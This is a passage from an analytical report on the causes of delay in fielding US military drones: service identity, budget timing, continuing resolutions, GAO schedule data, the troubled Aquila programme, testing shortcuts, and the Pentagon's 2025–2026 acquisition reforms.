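An internal Army study in 2011 confirmed that remote operation was more efficient, but the Army kept deploying its operators. Scharre attributes this mainly to identity, since soldiers see their job as going to war and pilots see theirs as flying aircraft. He adds that the Army feared losing its drones to the Air Force if it copied Air Force methods. Identity affected how each service used the drone and how many missions it got from each operator, but both services still bought it.

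The Fire Scout, a pilotless Navy helicopter, shows that a drone can be slow to enter service even when pilots do not object, if the aircraft is weak or its purpose uncertain. Grant found little hostility from helicopter crews, because the Fire Scout did not threaten their work and nobody asked them to fly it as well. But the first version was too small and could not stay up long enough. The Navy replaced it with larger versions over about a decade, and the programme did not pass its production decision until 2011. An officer said that the Fire Scout had no clear mission at first.

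The Pioneer had a purpose and proved useful from 1991 onwards, yet the Navy gave it up in 2002 without a replacement ready. This may be because, as Grant notes, the Navy had always treated it as a stopgap. The decision may also reflect its safety record. Early Pioneers had 363 accidents per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 15 to 25 for an acceptable aircraft, and a later version still had 139.

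The contest between the Global Hawk and the U-2 is the clearest evidence against blaming pilots alone. In 1996 Fogleman, the Air Force chief and himself a pilot, said that drones would replace the U-2 by 2010, and the defence secretary agreed. Congress and the U-2's manufacturer, Lockheed, fought the change. In Ehrhard's account, the U-2's supporters outside the Air Force obstructed the drone while Fogleman promoted it.

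Crashes also show how much support a programme has. DarkStar did not fly again for more than two years after its crash, and by the end it had few defenders left in the Pentagon. The Air Force took over the Predator despite the two losses over Bosnia, and General Atomics won its CCA production contract within three months of its prototype's crash. The comparison is not exact, because DarkStar's fault was harder to correct. But commanders wanted the Predator's video every day, and the Air Force had already planned its fighter force around the CCA.

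## How much delay comes from budgets, testing and the buying process?

Even a drone with strong supporters inside a service needs money in the right account at the right time. A successful test usually comes too late for the next American defence budget, so production money may be 18 to 30 months away even if nothing else goes wrong. That wait is a large share of the median lag of just over three years among the fielded systems counted earlier. It explains much less of the longest delays, which were caused more by immature technology and growing requirements.

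### A working prototype with no money

The valley of death is the usual name for the gap between a prototype that works and a programme of record with the money to produce it. Part of the gap is a matter of dates. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) explains that the Pentagon's budget process typically begins more than two years before the year in which the services spend the money. Suppose a drone passes its first demonstration in March 2027:

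1. The president has normally sent Congress the request for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027, so the drone has missed that budget.
2. During 2027 each service writes a five-year funding plan that begins with fiscal 2029. The drone's supporters have to win a place in it.
3. The Pentagon turns the first year of the plan into a detailed request, which goes to Congress early in 2028.
4. Fiscal 2029 begins in October 2028. If Congress has passed the budget by then, production money arrives 19 months after the test.

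Supporters who fail at step 2 must wait until October 2029, 31 months after the test. Seraphin's *Streamlining Defense Procurement to Bridge the Valley of Death* likewise describes getting money for most new ideas as essentially a two-year effort.

Officials could avoid the wait by asking for production money before the test, but Federal News Network reports that this is very difficult two years before a prototype exists. They may not know which of the Pentagon's 1,800 budget lines the machine belongs in. Until the 1970s the services had more room to adjust, because they could move about 8 per cent of the defence budget to new priorities during the year.

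Congress provides research and procurement funds in separate accounts, so leftover research money does not solve the problem. A service normally pays for a prototype from the research account and for a squadron's aircraft from the procurement account. The Air Force had to request both kinds of funding for the CCA in 2027.

Several of the faster drones avoided the wait for funding because money was already available. The National Reconnaissance Office paid for the Lightning Bug, and an existing budget line for targets covered the QF-16.

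### What a stopgap budget forbids

Congress often fails to pass a budget before the fiscal year begins and instead passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly keeps spending at the previous year's level. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Impact of Continuing Resolutions on DoD Acquisition Programs* (2025) counted stopgaps in nine of the previous ten fiscal years. These laws prevented the Pentagon from starting new programmes or raising production rates, which a service needs to do after a successful prototype.

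The current stopgap funding law runs until 11 December 2026. According to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the law bars the Pentagon from starting production of anything that had no production money in fiscal 2026 or earlier. Unless Congress has made an exception, the CCA seems to fall under this rule, since its first procurement request is in the 2027 budget.

New programmes are often small, so a stopgap budget can hold up many of them without affecting much of total spending. In 2024 Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, objected that a proposed six-month stopgap would block 168 new programmes worth $4.3 billion, or about $26 million each, Defense Daily reported. He said it would also hold back 101 production increases worth $39.8 billion. Austin was trying to defeat the proposal, so he had an incentive to make the list long.

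The effect on schedules is less clear. GAO found that a sample of programmes under the stopgaps of fiscal 2017 to 2020 had avoided delays and cost increases, although the sample was too small to represent all programmes. One likely reason is that managers expect a stopgap and plan new contracts for later in the year. A contract planned for January and signed that month counts as on schedule, but the unit still gets its equipment three months later than if the money had arrived in October.

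### Why something else has to shrink

A new programme also competes for money with everything already in the five-year plan. *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), an essay from CNAS, a Washington research institute, argues that new weapons rarely get new money, so a service has to cut or end an existing programme to pay for them. The Pentagon's reconnaissance office found in the 1990s that existing programmes often have more defenders than new ones.

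The essay describes a further gap after production has begun. A company may sell the Pentagon tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment a year, yet never get the long-term funding of $100 million or more that comes with a programme of record. Commands that like the equipment can buy a limited number, but they rarely control the larger budget. Brian Katz, who wrote the essay, works for a defence technology company backed by venture capital, so he has an interest in this argument. He nevertheless reports some progress, with start-ups' share of Pentagon contract spending rising from 0.6 per cent in 2024 to 1.3 per cent in 2025.

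Losing bidders challenged the contract for the Navy's low-band jammer, a pod for a crewed aircraft, and the disputes took almost four years. GAO reports that the Navy moved some of the jammer's money to other programmes during that time. The programme office now expects a delay of up to ten years unless it gets more funding.

GAO found that the Pentagon also has an incentive to commit funds quickly so that another programme does not get them. This helps old programmes survive poor results, which leaves less money for new ones.

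### What the 12-year average measures

GAO's July 2026 review covered 104 costly weapon programmes, but its average of just over 12 years to deliver a capability applies only to the 75 largest, the major defence acquisition programmes. These are generally expected to cost more than $1 billion to develop or more than $4.5 billion to buy. GAO counts from the start of the programme, usually when engineering development begins, to initial operational capability (IOC).

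Of the 75 programmes, 43 had reached IOC, after an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 still expected to reach it, after an average of 149 months, or nearly 12 and a half years. The other 15 had no date or a classified one. The average for the first two groups combined is about 11.4 years. The published figure of just over 12 years is closer to what unfinished programmes expected than to what finished ones took. A year earlier, the average was almost 12 years.

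GAO's measure differs from the lag after demonstration because it starts when a programme begins. That may be years before a system first performs its function, in which case the measure includes the time needed to build it, or after a successful demonstration, in which case it misses the wait before the programme began. The measure also relies partly on planned dates, which tend to slip, and leaves out most cheap drones. In 1997 the Pentagon expected to spend about $579 million to develop and buy the Predator, well below today's threshold for a major programme even after inflation.

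The average is still useful as a base rate, because most of the programmes in it are not drones. The Triton took about 15 years to go from the Navy's choice of design to IOC, four years longer than the average finished programme. At least 11 of those years look ordinary for a major American weapon, and the engineering problems described earlier account for some of the rest.

Crewed systems have also run late or failed in the same period. The first 13 follow-on destroyers of the Navy's newest type are 55 months behind schedule, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. The Army ended its M-10 Booker armoured vehicle programme after more than seven years, and the Navy cut a planned class of 20 frigates to two.

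The Orca, a large uncrewed submarine that the Navy began developing in fiscal 2017 to lay mines, is about five years late. Although the Orca must work alone underwater, GAO attributes the delay to trouble finding materials and building the pressure vessels that protect equipment at depth. Some software was also late, even though Boeing had reused software from an earlier vehicle. Blaming autonomy for a drone's delay therefore requires evidence that the drone was later than a crewed machine of similar cost and novelty, and for reasons that a crewed machine would not share.

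### The five-year route

Congress and the Pentagon have tried to shorten the wait with the middle tier of acquisition, but 18 of the 40 programmes in GAO's count began with immature technology. On GAO's nine-point scale, a technology is generally considered mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some programmes began at level 3 or 4, which is closer to a laboratory experiment.

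A five-year limit does little to help a programme that still needs several years of basic engineering. Eight of the programmes that started with immature technology are still on the fast route, and the technology is still immature in seven of them. A Navy hypersonic missile programme left the route early without delivering anything. The project to fit new engines to the B-52 bomber moved to the ordinary route and is now expected to take 14 years in all.

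The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, entered the acquisition route with technology at readiness level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But it was a new version of a fighter that the Air Force already flew, so its speed may be due more to the choice of project than to the route. The same may be true of weapons developed in wartime.

GAO wants the Pentagon to allow only mature technology into the fast route, or to develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed. This would make the route's record look better, but someone would still have to develop the immature parts, and GAO notes that the Pentagon lacks a good way to do that. The CCA programme comes close to following this advice by buying the aircraft and the mission autonomy software under separate contracts.

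### The Aquila

The Army's Aquila is the best-documented case of a drone that grew too complicated. The Army originally wanted a propeller aircraft that four soldiers could carry, to send commanders live pictures of enemy forces that their ground observers couldn't see. GAO (1977) reported that design and procedural difficulties had raised its cost and delayed it before full development began.

In 1979 the Army began a 43-month development programme. By 1987 it had extended this to 95 months, and GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1987) gives the reason for each extension:

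| Cause | Planned length of development | Months added |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with the radio link | 43 to 52 months | 9 |
| The Army cut one year's funding | 52 to 70 months | 18 |
| Continued poor performance | 70 to 95 months | 25 |

Losing a year of funding delayed the programme by 18 months, perhaps because teams and suppliers take time to start again. This was about a third of the total delay, and technical problems caused the rest.

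The Aquila's technical problems came largely from what the Army wanted to put into a small aircraft. In *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, testimony to Congress for GAO, Rodrigues (1997) lists an autopilot, sensors for day and night, a laser to guide artillery shells and the ability to survive Soviet air defences. To survive, the aircraft needed a radio link that resisted jamming, but that link worsened the video and made targets harder for operators to see. The Army also moved the launch site farther behind the front. The Aquila could fly for three hours, so the longer journey could cut its time over the target from two and a half hours to two or less.

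The expected cost of development rose from $123 million to $868 million. The Army cut the number of aircraft it planned to buy from 780 to 376, but expected to pay more than twice as much for them. Procurement cost per aircraft, including ground equipment, rose from about $0.6 million to $3.1 million before adjusting for inflation.

The Aquila succeeded on only seven of 105 flights in its test at Fort Hood, Texas, from November 1986 to March 1987. Only 36 flights took off within the required hour, and operators found 15 per cent of the groups of armoured vehicles set out for them. Once they found a target, the Aquila guided shells to it well, and 13 of 17 hit. The Army's standard was not demanding, since its criteria for the separate steps, taken together, required a success rate of at most 24 per cent.

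The Pentagon replied that the Aquila was the most advanced drone of its kind and that the main problem was troops who did not yet know how to use it. GAO accepted that training would help, but thought the failures in launching, finding targets and avoiding air defences came mostly from the drone itself. Rodrigues dates the end of the programme to 1987 in one place and 1988 in another. The formal end more likely came in 1988, since the Army was still planning another test and a production decision in October 1987. By then the Army had worked on the Aquila for about a decade.

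### What happened when the Pentagon hurried

Operational testing took only about four months of the Aquila's long history. It mostly revealed existing problems, though it looks like a cause of delay because it comes just before the production decision. Without it, the Army might have spent another $1.2 billion on aircraft that soldiers could not use.

Skipping or ignoring tests caused problems with the next American drones. The Navy bought the Pioneer without the usual development phase for about $88 million, then spent another $50 million to bring it up to what it called a "minimum essential capability". The Hunter, a reconnaissance drone for ground commanders, fared worse. Its range depended on one aircraft relaying pictures from another, and in 1992 only four of 11 relay flights succeeded. The Pentagon still ordered seven systems for $171 million early in 1993. Deliveries began in May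 1994, and several aircraft crashed. The Pentagon let the contract expire in January 1996.

Newer equipment has had the same trouble. The Army bought nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions of its Integrated Visual Augmentation System, which displays information in front of soldiers' eyes. The headsets do not meet soldiers' needs, and GAO reports that they will go into storage.

But the military can also be too cautious. The Pioneer proved useful in the 1991 Gulf War despite its faults, and the Predator went to Bosnia before the Pentagon had finished evaluating it. Both drones were cheap, the services bought few at first, and nobody was aboard when they crashed. The Pentagon also limited its losses on the Hunter by stopping at seven systems, after planning to buy 52 for about $2 billion.

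It would therefore be sensible to send a few early machines to units and delay the large order until ordinary crews have used them. This suits cheap reconnaissance drones better than weapons that choose their own targets, because one failure of such a weapon could kill friendly troops or civilians, and learned software needs far more trials.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Pentagon published an Acquisition Transformation Strategy, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered changes to how the Pentagon buys weapons and sets requirements. The strategy aims to replace the lengthy comparison of alternatives before a programme begins, fit test plans to the size of the programme, and use more commercial products. Officials would also manage groups of related weapons instead of single programmes. Congress added further changes in the defence act for fiscal 2026.

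Managing weapons in groups could help new drones most. An official responsible for several related programmes could cut spending on a weak one to pay for a strong new one, without first winning a service-wide budget dispute. This will work only if Congress lets the official move money between budget lines. In 2024 an official commission proposed replacing the budget process (CRS, 2024), but the stopgap funding bill passed in September 2026 contains the usual bans on new production.

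GAO is cautious about the reforms because the Pentagon struggled to carry out earlier ones. Most of the programmes it surveyed this year reported problems with their acquisition workforce and had not replaced staff who left, so the Pentagon is trying to buy weapons faster with fewer people. Reorganisation can also cause delay. In September 2025 the Navy secretary created a new office for robotic and autonomous systems and paused all new Navy contracts and buying decisions for these systems while staff prepared a plan. The plan was still unfinished in January 2026.

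Fixed-price contracts make the company pay for cost overruns above an agreed limit, which protects the budget but does not make engineering easier. The Navy's MQ-25 tanker drone has such a contract, and its IOC has still slipped by two and a half years. Officials also told GAO that the contract had left them without data on what the aircraft actually cost to build, which they now need to buy spare parts.

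Competition is easier to justify when rivals build and fly real aircraft, as they did for the CCA, because the government sees what each one can do before ordering many. But a losing company may challenge the result, as bidders for the Navy's jammer did.
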